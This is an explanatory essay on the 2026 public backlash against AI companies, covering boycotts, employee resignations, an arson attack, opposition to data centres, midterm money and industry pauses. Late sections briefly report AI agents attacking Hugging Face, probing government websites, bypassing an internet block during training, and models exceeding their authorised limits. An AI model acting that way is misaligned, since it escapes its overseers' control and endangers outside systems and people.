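### The campaign to cancel ChatGPT

The largest consumer action against an AI company is QuitGPT, a campaign that asks people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, delete the app and use a competitor. It started in January 2026 and began to spread widely in early February. Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* describes it as a political and ethical protest. The organisers objected that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had donated $25 million to a pro-Trump fund, and that US immigration authorities were using OpenAI's technology.

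Their theory of how a boycott could work had little to do with AI safety either. According to Attack of the Fanboy, a gaming site, a video by the marketing professor Scott Galloway inspired them. He argued that if OpenAI lost enough subscribers, the stock market would suffer, and that the threat of a downturn might influence the president.

The campaign grew much bigger at the end of February, when OpenAI signed its deal with the Pentagon. FOX 13's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* reports the organisers' claim that more than 2.5 million people had taken part. This total counts people who cancelled a subscription, pledged to stop using the app or only shared news of the boycott on social media. Nobody outside the campaign seems to have verified it. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, so OpenAI would have lost less than 0.3% of them even if all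 2.5 million had been weekly users who left for good.

Some people certainly left ChatGPT. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* reports that American uninstalls of the mobile app rose by 295% after the deal, while downloads fell by 13%. One-star reviews rose by 775% in a day. Although these changes are large, they cover only a few days, and if few people normally delete the app, uninstalls can quadruple without much effect on the total number of users. The article also says ChatGPT was losing subscribers and market share to Claude, but a company's market share can shrink while its number of users grows. Usage may have dipped, but these figures can't show a lasting fall.

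Dana Fisher, a sociologist at American University, says a few cancellations rarely sway a company but enough of them can put pressure on it, according to Attack of the Fanboy. By that standard, QuitGPT was probably too small to threaten OpenAI's income, though it may have mattered more to the company's image.

QuitGPT is poor evidence of public opinion on extinction. Many of those who left ChatGPT moved to Claude, whose maker, Anthropic, warns of extinction more than any other company and is trying to build much the same technology. Switching achieves little for someone who fears superintelligence. Some Britons told Opinium that the warnings had made them use AI less, which is the closest thing to a boycott over extinction, though nobody organised it.

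### Dissent inside the companies

Employees who object to the risk usually have more to lose than protesters or customers. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he thought he would lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would let former staff keep their shares. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, resigned a few weeks after Kokotajlo and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

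That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which listed human extinction among the possible dangers. They wanted companies to let employees criticise them and to protect those who raise concerns about risk, but they didn't ask anyone to stop building the technology.

Extinction is only one of the reasons people give for leaving AI companies. In early 2026 Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI because it was putting advertisements in ChatGPT, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its robotics work, left over the Pentagon deal. Mrinank Sharma wrote on leaving Anthropic that "the world is in peril", but he blamed several connected crises, including AI. Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September 2026, was much more specific about extinction.

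More than 1,000 researchers at the leading AI companies signed the July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned of a "real risk" that AI's capabilities could accelerate beyond humanity's ability to understand or control them, as IBTimes UK reports, citing The Guardian. The title implies that they wanted development to go at a controlled pace, whereas Stop AI demands a permanent ban.

Coxon named no sources for his account of fear inside the companies. The letter partly fills that gap, because more than 1,000 people had signed a similar warning two months earlier. The quoted warning is still weaker than his claim, since it doesn't say that everyone would die. Signing a letter with 1,000 colleagues is also a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, and it lets people keep building the technology that worries them. A critic could accuse the signatories of the same inconsistency as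 their employers, but they could answer, more convincingly than a chief executive could, that they don't decide how fast the company goes.

### Attacks and threats

Early on Friday 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and set an exterior gate on fire. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters later that morning. Prosecutors say he threatened to burn the building down and kill everyone inside.

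California has charged him with attempted arson and the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard. These charges carry 19 years to life in prison. He also faces federal charges of possessing an unregistered firearm, a legal category that includes incendiary devices, and of damaging property with explosives. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May, according to WTOP News' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026).

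According to court filings, Moreno-Gama was carrying a document that opposed AI, warned of humanity's "impending extinction" and threatened Altman and other executives. The FBI's acting head in San Francisco said the attack was planned and targeted.

His public defender, Diamond Ward, instead blamed a mental health crisis and told reporters in April that the attack was a "property crime, at best", according to WOKV's *Attorney for suspect in attack at Sam Altman’s home* (2026). His parents said that he had never harmed anyone and had recently begun to have mental health problems. On 8 July the court heard that he has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which is treatment instead of prosecution, but Ward said the defence wasn't pursuing that for now. She said he had acute psychosis at the time of the attack. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI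 CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that his preliminary hearing, where a judge decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial, was set for 19 August.

The two explanations could both be true, since a person can be psychotic and also hold a belief that many healthy people share. No court has yet decided what he did or why. Whatever a court decides, one man's alleged crime is not a measure of public anger at the companies.

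Two days after the fire, someone in a moving car fired a shot outside Altman's home. Police arrested two people on suspicion of negligent discharge of a firearm, according to The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing*. Nothing published about the arrests connects them with opposition to AI.

Earlier that week, on 6 April, someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, a city councillor in Indianapolis who had supported a data centre in his district. Gibson and his young son were at home but weren't hurt. The shooter left a note that read "No data centers". The police announced no arrest in the days after the shooting. The note is the main evidence of motive, and it doesn't mention extinction.

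In November 2025 Stop AI expelled one of its founders, Sam Kirchner, saying he had assaulted another member and renounced nonviolence. The group told the police it feared he might be a danger to people at AI companies. The San Francisco police then warned that he might pose a violent threat to OpenAI, and he disappeared. When his former colleagues appealed to him on a livestream in 2026 to get in touch, nobody in Stop AI had seen him since he disappeared.

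Groups that warn of extinction immediately condemned the attack on Altman's home. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, said violence and intimidation "have no place in the conversation about the future of AI". PauseAI said Moreno-Gama had no role in the group but had joined its online forum about two years earlier. He had posted about 34 messages there, according to Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026). PauseAI said none contained an explicit call for violence, though someone had flagged one as "ambiguous".

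Critics of these groups can reasonably ask whether their message invites violence. An unstable listener who hears that a few executives are about to kill everyone may conclude that anything is justified to stop them. But an attack couldn't be justified even by its results. OpenAI would appoint another chief executive and its rivals would carry on, so the attack would endanger people without making anyone safer. It would also discredit everyone who gives the same warning peacefully.

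Altman responded with a photograph of his husband and their small child, which he hoped might dissuade the next attacker. In a blog post that SFist's *Young Man Who Allegedly Came From Texas to Kill Sam Altman* (2026) quotes, he said he had underestimated "the power of words and narratives" and asked people to tone down their rhetoric and tactics. He also wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified", and that much of the criticism of his industry comes from sincere concern about very high stakes.

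## How much of the wider backlash concerns extinction

Most organised opposition to AI in the United States is about data centres, the large buildings full of computers where companies train and run their models. Residents who want to keep one out can speak at a zoning hearing, sue the developer, vote out the council or, in some places, put a ban on the ballot. Far more people have done these things than have joined a protest about extinction.

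### Opposition to data centres

In March 2026, 71% of Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their area (48% strongly) and only 7% were strongly in favour, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. In the same survey, 53% opposed a nuclear power plant in their area, and opposition to nuclear plants has never passed 63% since Gallup first asked in 2001.

An Annenberg poll from around the same time as Gallup's found only 49% opposed to a local data centre. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports that the figure had reached 61% by the summer. The different answer options probably explain much of the gap between the two pollsters. A quarter of Annenberg's summer respondents said they neither supported nor opposed a local data centre, while Gallup made people choose a side.

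Comparing each pollster's own results over time is safer than comparing results from different pollsters. *How America Turned Against AI According to the Poll Data* (Alberto, 2026) collects several such series, and three of them appear below with Annenberg's.

| Pollster and population | What people said | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change Research, US voters | Oppose local data centres | 26% (March 2025) | 65% (April 2026) |
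| Marquette, Wisconsin voters | Costs of large data centres outweigh benefits | 55% (October 2025) | 70% (February 2026) |
| Washington Post–Schar School, Virginia voters | Comfortable with a data centre nearby | 69% (2023) | 35% (April 2026) |
| Annenberg, US adult citizens | Oppose local data centres | 49% (February–March 2026) | 61% (June–July 2026) |

Opinion on most political questions moves by a few points a year, so these are very large changes. They also affected developers. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 48 projects worth about $156 billion in 2025, according to Data Center Watch figures cited in a Wall Street Journal article in Mint. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 such projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026 alone.

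Data Center Watch is a project of the AI intelligence firm 10a Labs, according to PYMNTS's *Community Resistance Emerges as Major Obstacle to US Data Center Expansion* (2026). Its totals combine projects that opponents blocked with projects they only delayed. Data Center Watch's earlier report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, counted $18 billion in blocked projects and $46 billion in delayed ones, so delays made up nearly three-quarters of the total. The climate news outlet Heatmap counts only cancellations. It found that local backlash caused 20 in the first quarter of 2026, a record but far below Data Center Watch's 75. Both counts depend on judgments about why projects failed, and developers were also short of permits and equipment.

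Some officials who approved data centres lost their seats. Voters in Festus, Missouri, removed four city council members a week after they approved a $6 billion project. State officials began to make concessions too, and by the summer New York and Texas had both paused permits for large data centres. However, the advocacy group Public Citizen found that Texas was still issuing some after its governor said it would stop.

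### The midterm elections

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures about data centres. They favoured new limits or requirements in 40, according to the full count in National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, which declined to add an extra review for industrial projects. In April, Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* had listed only about five for the whole year.

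Other trackers report different totals because they include different measures. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports 44 restrictive measures, based on a consultancy's tally. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) includes zoning referendums on particular sites and nonbinding ballot questions.

Some of the data centre measures that voters approved were not outright bans, so headlines saying every state "voted to ban" data centres go too far. Ohio had 21 of the measures, and *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists five Ohio towns that approved outright bans and four that banned only data centres using more than 25 megawatts. That limit allows ordinary data centres but excludes the enormous ones that AI companies want. Elsewhere, voters approved pauses of about 180 days or a rule that residents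 must consent first. One of the harshest measures was in Kansas, where voters approved a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that 77% of voters across all the measures opposed data-centre development. These towns weren't typical, since more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, in places where somebody was already angry enough to collect signatures. But statewide polls in Ohio also found majorities against data centres, with 55% opposed to one in their community in one survey and 71% in favour of a temporary ban in another.

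The effect on candidates is harder to judge. *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (PBS News, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress, and took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia after long periods of Republican control, with tough positions on data centres in their platforms. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa beat Governor Greg Abbott after calling for a moratorium. James Talarico, who won the state's open Senate seat, wanted to end a sales tax exemption for data centres that may cost $3.3 billion, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him 50% to 45.1%.

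None of these positions depends on a view about extinction. A candidate who thinks superintelligence will never exist can still oppose a tax break for a trillion-dollar company.

Many voters said data centres affected their vote, but that doesn't by itself show that AI decided the election. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that in NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters said data centres were crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. An NBC poll in October had found that only 3% considered AI data centres the most important issue facing the country. Both polls can be right, because a voter can call several issues major factors but name only one as the most important. Some accounts of the exit poll also say it asked about "AI and data centers" together, in which case the combined 56% would include people with other worries about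 AI.

Questions that make voters choose between issues give a better idea of their priorities. Most of the roughly 80,000 people in the AP Voter Poll named the economy or the state of democracy as the top issue, and about four in ten said they were voting to oppose Trump, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Opposition to data centres wasn't decisive, at least among Republicans. Most of them told exit pollsters they didn't want a data centre in their area, but they still voted mainly for Republicans, as CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports.

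Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) mentions that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't, which complicates the claim that the issue won the election for the party. The magazine suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres, so the issue no longer distinguished the candidates. The finding doesn't show that the message failed, because the analysis comes from a post on X and campaigns in difficult districts may have been more likely to run the advertisements.

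Aidan Yao, an investment strategist, told Reuters that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. His description fits the 41 local measures well but fits the congressional races poorly, because voters in those races were thinking about a very unpopular president and could point to data centres as one more example of high prices.

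### The reasons people give

Pollsters usually read people a list of worries and ask about each. Nearly everyone agrees with nearly all of them, so the results can't show which worry matters most to people. Gallup avoided this problem in an April web survey by asking opponents of local data centres to explain in their own words why they were opposed.

Half of the data centre opponents Gallup polled mentioned the resources a data centre uses, with 18% naming water and 18% energy. Pollution, including noise, was mentioned by 16%. About one in five talked about traffic, crowding or better uses for the land, and a similar share about costs such as higher utility bills. Most of the remaining opposition came from concerns about AI itself, but Gallup doesn't report how many of those concerns were about extinction. Because people could give more than one reason, subtracting the other percentages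 from 100 doesn't give the share who raised concerns about AI.

Opponents of data centres are only part of the public, and someone asked about a building will naturally talk about the building. The evidence on AI in general comes from questions of very different kinds:

| Concern | Evidence | How people were asked |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity and water | Half of data-centre opponents mention resource use (Gallup) | In their own words |
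| Jobs | 64% fear job losses, the most common fear in every state (Anthropic) | Choosing from a list |
| Children | Far more expect AI to harm children's safety online than to help it, a gap of 50 points (Annenberg) | Rating each area separately |
| Concentration of wealth | Accounts by organisers and campaigners | No comparable poll |
| Loss of control | 33% worry more about AI agents acting alone than about people misusing AI (Quinnipiac) | Choosing between two dangers |
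| Extinction | 27% think it likely, but only 6% put AI of any kind among their top two issues (The Argument) | A direct question, then a choice of issues |

This table isn't precise enough to support a strict ranking of concerns. But many people express concern about jobs and household costs however the question is asked, while many express concern about extinction only when a pollster names it. Annenberg asked respondents how they expected AI to affect 13 areas of life, a list that didn't include extinction. They were most pessimistic about privacy, where 69% expected AI to do harm and 6% expected it to do good. Medical research was the only area where more people expected good than harm.

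The concern about wealth is more visible in what organisers say than in any survey. Matthew Rodriguez, who co-founded a campaign group in El Paso, told Ruddock that rural voters saw that the people "who are closing our schools" were "also giving billions to data centers". Jamil Davis, who organises Black voters in northern Florida, told Capital B that utility bills and data centres came up almost every time he knocked on a door. He complained that companies choose poor and mostly Black communities for their data centres. Organisers hear from many voters, but they choose which remarks to repeat.

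One person can have several reasons for joining the backlash. Ndubisi Okoye, an advertising creative director and muralist in Detroit, wrote to a regulator to oppose a data centre near Ann Arbor. He told the Wall Street Journal that he objected to its effect on the environment and worried about what AI would do to his opportunities as an artist. A pollster who recorded only his first answer would miss his concern about AI's effect on his work.

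People may also give practical reasons because those are the kind a zoning board will listen to. Research on moralisation found that people who objected to AI on principle tended to give practical reasons, so some complaints about water may stand in for a deeper dislike. Gallup's comparison with nuclear power hints at this, since it is a little surprising that people would rather live near a reactor than a data centre if they care only about danger and disruption. But a reactor supplies electricity and a data centre consumes it, which could explain the preference without any moral conviction.

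Opposition to local data centres seems to depend only somewhat on people's opinion of AI. In Annenberg's survey, 54% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of the heaviest users, but the two groups opposed a local data centre at similar rates (64% and 60%). CBS News, however, found that voters who expected AI to help society were more open to one.

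Fear of extinction would be an odd reason for a town to ban data centers, because a superintelligence trained in the next county would be just as dangerous. Analysts expect some of the contested projects to move to other states. But if enough places refuse them, the whole industry could struggle to get computing power, and David Krueger told Canadian parliamentarians that the AI race would slow sharply without chips and energy. Objections to noise and electricity bills may therefore delay superintelligence more than objections to the technology itself. It is too early to tell, because many of the projects have only been delayed, not cancelled.

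### Whether the companies' warnings caused it

Chris Lehane, who runs global affairs at OpenAI, blames part of the hostility on lingering anger at social media companies, bad press, and "doomers" who peddle worst-case scenarios. He told the Wall Street Journal that constantly talking about AI in terms of fear is going to "drive fear". If Lehane is right, OpenAI's chief executive helped cause the backlash by signing the extinction statement in 2023.

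The warnings of September 2026 came too late to have started the backlash. Change Research had recorded 65% opposition by April. Annenberg finished its summer survey on 19 July, two days before OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* (Levy, 2026) described an altered election on 27 August, twelve days before Coxon's resignation. Critics of data centres had already done well in the November 2025 elections (Fortune, 2025), though there were no exit polls to confirm that the issue had moved votes.

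The September warnings do not seem to have added much to opposition to data centres either. Heatmap found 75% opposed to them in their communities in August, and 76% of voters told NBC's exit poll in November that they would oppose one. The two polls covered different groups, so we could be missing a small effect, but there is no sign of a jump.

Earlier warnings are harder to rule out as a cause, because executives had been talking about extinction for years before anybody counted cancelled data centres, but the delay weakens this explanation. After the extinction statement of May 2023, the share of Americans who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good fell for two years. In Virginia, which has more experience of data centres than most states, 69% of voters were still comfortable with having one nearby in 2023. If the warnings caused the anger, they did so only after a long delay, once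 people were also angry about construction and electricity prices.

The changes in opinion over time also fit local costs better than fear of extinction. Between the spring and summer of 2026, opposition to data centres rose by 12 points in Annenberg's surveys, while the share expecting AI to harm the country was essentially unchanged, going from 42% to 39%. If fear of AI had driven the opposition, that share would presumably have risen too. In Wisconsin, the share of Democrats who thought data centres cost more than they were worth rose from 56% to 85% in four months, while the share of Republicans rose only from 53% to 55%. A warning of human extinction shouldn't alarm one party so much more than the other, so Trump's enthusiasm for data centres is a likelier reason for that gap.

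Warnings about jobs are a more likely cause of the backlash than warnings about extinction. Executives have predicted that AI will eliminate many white-collar jobs, and some have cited AI as the reason for layoffs. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager who now runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said that data centres represent voters' fear "about being replaced by AI", together with rising energy prices and the corruption of "Big Tech oligarchs". His organisation campaigns on AI safety, so he would probably have mentioned extinction if he thought voters cared about it most.

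A more modest view is that local grievances started the backlash and the warnings gave it a moral vocabulary. A complaint about a noisy building can sound petty, but not if the company that owns it admits to risking everyone's life. This view is plausible, but there is very little evidence for it. Opponents of data centres certainly use moral language. In footage from New Jersey in PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*, one woman threatens officials with legal action to protect "the children, nature and everything that you are destroying". Another says "We're afraid for our lives", but doesn't explain in the clip what she is afraid of. The other recorded complaints are about fairness, pollution, corruption and lack of consent, and people used the same language about chemical plants and motorways long before Altman or Amodei ran a company. Lack of consent is the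 only complaint these residents clearly share with Coxon, who also thought that a private company shouldn't make the decision alone.

The academics who attacked the extinction statement in 2023 had the opposite worry to Lehane's. They expected talk of extinction to distract people from the harms AI was already doing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its immediate effects on society, such as bias and misinformation, or about its benefits. Everyone then said how concerned they were about various dangers.

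Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they had read, participants worried much more about the immediate harms. So one of the main objections to warning the public about extinction, that it distracts people from immediate harms, looks wrong, at least for individual readers. The result also fits the events of 2026, when tens of millions of people heard that AI might kill them and a great many still voted over water and electricity.

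The experiments don't show that extinction warnings increase anger about present harms, as Lehane's explanation requires. They measured concern, but a backlash also requires people to act. Participants could also rate one danger as serious without lowering their rating of another. A legislature has limited days in a session and a newspaper has only one front page, so extinction warnings could still distract these institutions from present harms even if they don't distract individuals.

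## How the companies and governments have responded

Like OpenAI's Chris Lehane, several technology executives have blamed other people for the public's hostility. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who also blames "doomers", has called the backlash "extremely hurtful", Futurism reports. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft complained in the autumn of 2025 that there were "so many cynics". In the spring, an executive at a data-centre conference in Washington said the industry faced "cave people" who oppose all development, according to Mint.

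Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, blames bad marketing for the public's dislike of AI. Students at the University of Arizona booed him in May when he praised AI in a graduation speech. After the November elections, he complained that the industry talks about AI's negatives and not its positives, according to TechRadar's *Our industry does a terrible job of marketing our benefits*. TechRadar replies that people can understand a chatbot and still not want to pay more for electricity because of it. Schmidt also suggested building large data centres far from towns, with their own power supply, which would address those complaints better than advertising could.

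Advertisers don't expect much from AI campaigns. One strategist quoted in Marketing Brew's *How do you advertise AI to an increasingly skeptical public?* said that recent campaigns aim only for "a couple notches above apathy". Another recommends describing what a product does without mentioning AI.

The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have conceded more. In August the investor Gavin Baker argued that Amodei's warnings had helped turn Americans against AI, and especially against data centres. Amodei replied that he had written about benefits as much as risks. According to the Ukrainian site InternetUA, he called the backlash a crisis of trust, in which ordinary people suspect companies, governments and the technology industry of always looking for a new way to trick them. Amodei has an obvious interest in this explanation, but polls support it to some extent, because opposition to data centres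 doesn't seem to have followed the warnings.

Altman told a conference in November that the industry had promoted cures and productivity without answering the fear that people would have to give up control of their future in exchange. He said the fear was well founded, according to Kiến Thức's *Sam Altman lý giải vì sao công chúng ngày càng ghét AI*. This fear is close to Coxon's complaint about consent but has little to do with noise or water.

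### Money for the midterms

The industry also spent heavily on the 2026 elections, on both sides of the argument about regulation. Most of the money went through two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The figures below come from *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (NDTV Profit), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

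| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light national rules that override state laws | Stricter safeguards |
| Donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife, $25 million | AI safety advocates, including Amodei, who gave $1 million |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

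Anthropic has also given millions of dollars to a non-profit associated with Public First, on condition that none of it pays for election campaigning. Other counts of the spending are lower. Stan cites a tracker that found $79 million across 68 congressional seats, a lower total partly because it leaves out the networks' spending on other races.

Leading the Future's success rate is a poor measure of its influence, because it spent most of its general-election money on safe seats. Sledge calculated from federal records that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. The networks had put $50.7 million into the primaries. Campaign-finance experts told him the groups had noticed how unpopular AI had become.

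Even the network's biggest victory was mixed. It spent more than $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, co-author of New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary in June, while Public First spent about $15 million to help him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. In South Carolina, a heavily Republican state, the network spent more than $4 million backing the Republican Darline Graham for the Senate, but she lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". In Florida, it spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor, and he then supported state AI regulation.

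The network also lost a donation over the Bores race. Brockman had planned to give another $25 million but withdrew after what NDTV Profit calls "massive pushback" from OpenAI's employees. He said the committee had become a "distraction" at the company, according to Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026). This is one of the clearest cases of disapproval changing an executive's behaviour, though the disapproval came from inside his own company.

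Brockman later signed a White House agreement on AI safety on OpenAI's behalf. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) contrasts this with his funding of a group that opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". OpenAI says he and his wife gave the money in a personal capacity. Brockman has written that being in favour of AI doesn't mean being against regulation. Someone might sign such an agreement because they sincerely want voluntary safeguards and think binding ones would be clumsy, or only because they want to avoid binding rules.

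### Promises to slow down and let outsiders in

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned. He wanted companies to improve their models more slowly, so that safety work could keep up, and proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuous, "employee-like" access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
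2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, and work out how to verify it.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would match it. The other two steps depend on other people, so the companies can support them without yet having to slow down.

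Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about the pace. He said AI had been speeding up the development of the next AI since about the summer, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He did not list public anger, but an executive might not admit to giving way to it, and the essay's timing leaves room to suspect that he did.

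Altman's agreement had limits. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, he told Politico in October that Anthropic's approach was a completely unacceptable trade-off. He wanted the technology to remain available to the public even if that meant some fraud and hacking. Anthropic answered that its proposed controls would apply only to the most advanced models with dangerous capabilities.

On 29 September six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They agreed to work with independent auditors and to make sure their AI doesn't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it is more likely to be embarrassed than punished.

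Anthropic started first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

An earlier METR project shows both the value of such access and its limits. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before. METR thought help from AI explained much of the increase. Nobody outside could have made that estimate from published information. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.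 Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers go faster.

The estimate is awkward for Amodei but doesn't show that he broke his word. Most of the year it covers came before his essay, and he had said that pacing didn't mean halting progress. A better test would compare the months before and after 12 September. Anthropic's planned share sale gives it a strong reason to keep improving its products.

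OpenAI announced its own arrangement on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them.

Many safety researchers thought this fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the organisations seem able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If employees outside an approved list contact Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards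 for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations and thinks the programme may well satisfy the accord, but not Altman's September pledge. Under Apollo's terms, which he quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but can't suppress a finding because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can reveal that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

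Employees may also be afraid to talk. Wiblin describes in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* how OpenAI fired three safety researchers in simultaneous meetings. The company later cited an unspecified breach of trust, and the Wall Street Journal linked the dismissals to an investigation of leaks. Whatever the reason, their former colleagues now have to be more careful about what they say to outsiders.

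### The pauses, and what caused them

In August OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th. Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and suspended some riskier training for several weeks. In late September OpenAI announced a broader pause in training and testing its most capable models with tools. It said an agent had bypassed a block on internet access during training and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked that pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Days later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

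Each decision followed a specific failure, and the August pauses came before Coxon's posts. Public pressure may therefore have contributed little. But the failures also caused much of the bad publicity, so the order of events isn't enough to tell whether the decisions were responses to the failures themselves or to public pressure.

It would help to know what companies do without public pressure. OpenAI moved to contain its agents on 20 July, the day before it told the public what they had done, so it didn't need a public outcry to take that first step. It would also help to look at companies that had bad publicity but no serious incident, since they should have paused too if pressure alone were enough. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, but he also implied that the industry didn't need to slow down. That sounds more like a decision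 about one product than a concession to public opinion.

A company's decision to end a pause is also evidence of whether it was worried about safety. If it was, it should resume when new safeguards work and stay paused until then, whether or not the public is still angry. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Outside evaluators could check whether it had them.

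Internal messages would be the best evidence of why managers stopped work. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the case makes the company's records public, they may show whether managers were discussing test results or headlines at the time. ITPro says political pressure forced OpenAI to let the evaluators in, but OpenAI said only that the programme supports its commitments under the accord.

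Pressure has more clearly changed how companies build data centres. They have accepted less favourable deals with local communities, offering job guarantees and investment in clean water, InternetUA reports, citing the Wall Street Journal. Teachers in one Louisiana parish got bonuses of $50,000. Large technology companies also promised, at Trump's urging, to pay more for their electricity. Residents who complained about water and bills have therefore won some concessions on both. The companies might have introduced the evaluators and pauses sought by people who fear extinction even without public pressure.

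### Washington and the states

Bernie Sanders had already proposed a ban on superintelligence and a moratorium on data centres before Coxon resigned. Other politicians became much more outspoken within two days of the resignation. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, accused the companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first", Axios reports, and Representative Ted Lieu renewed his push for a bipartisan AI "kill switch". Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were mandatory safeguards, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Ted Cruz agreed that AI needed guardrails.

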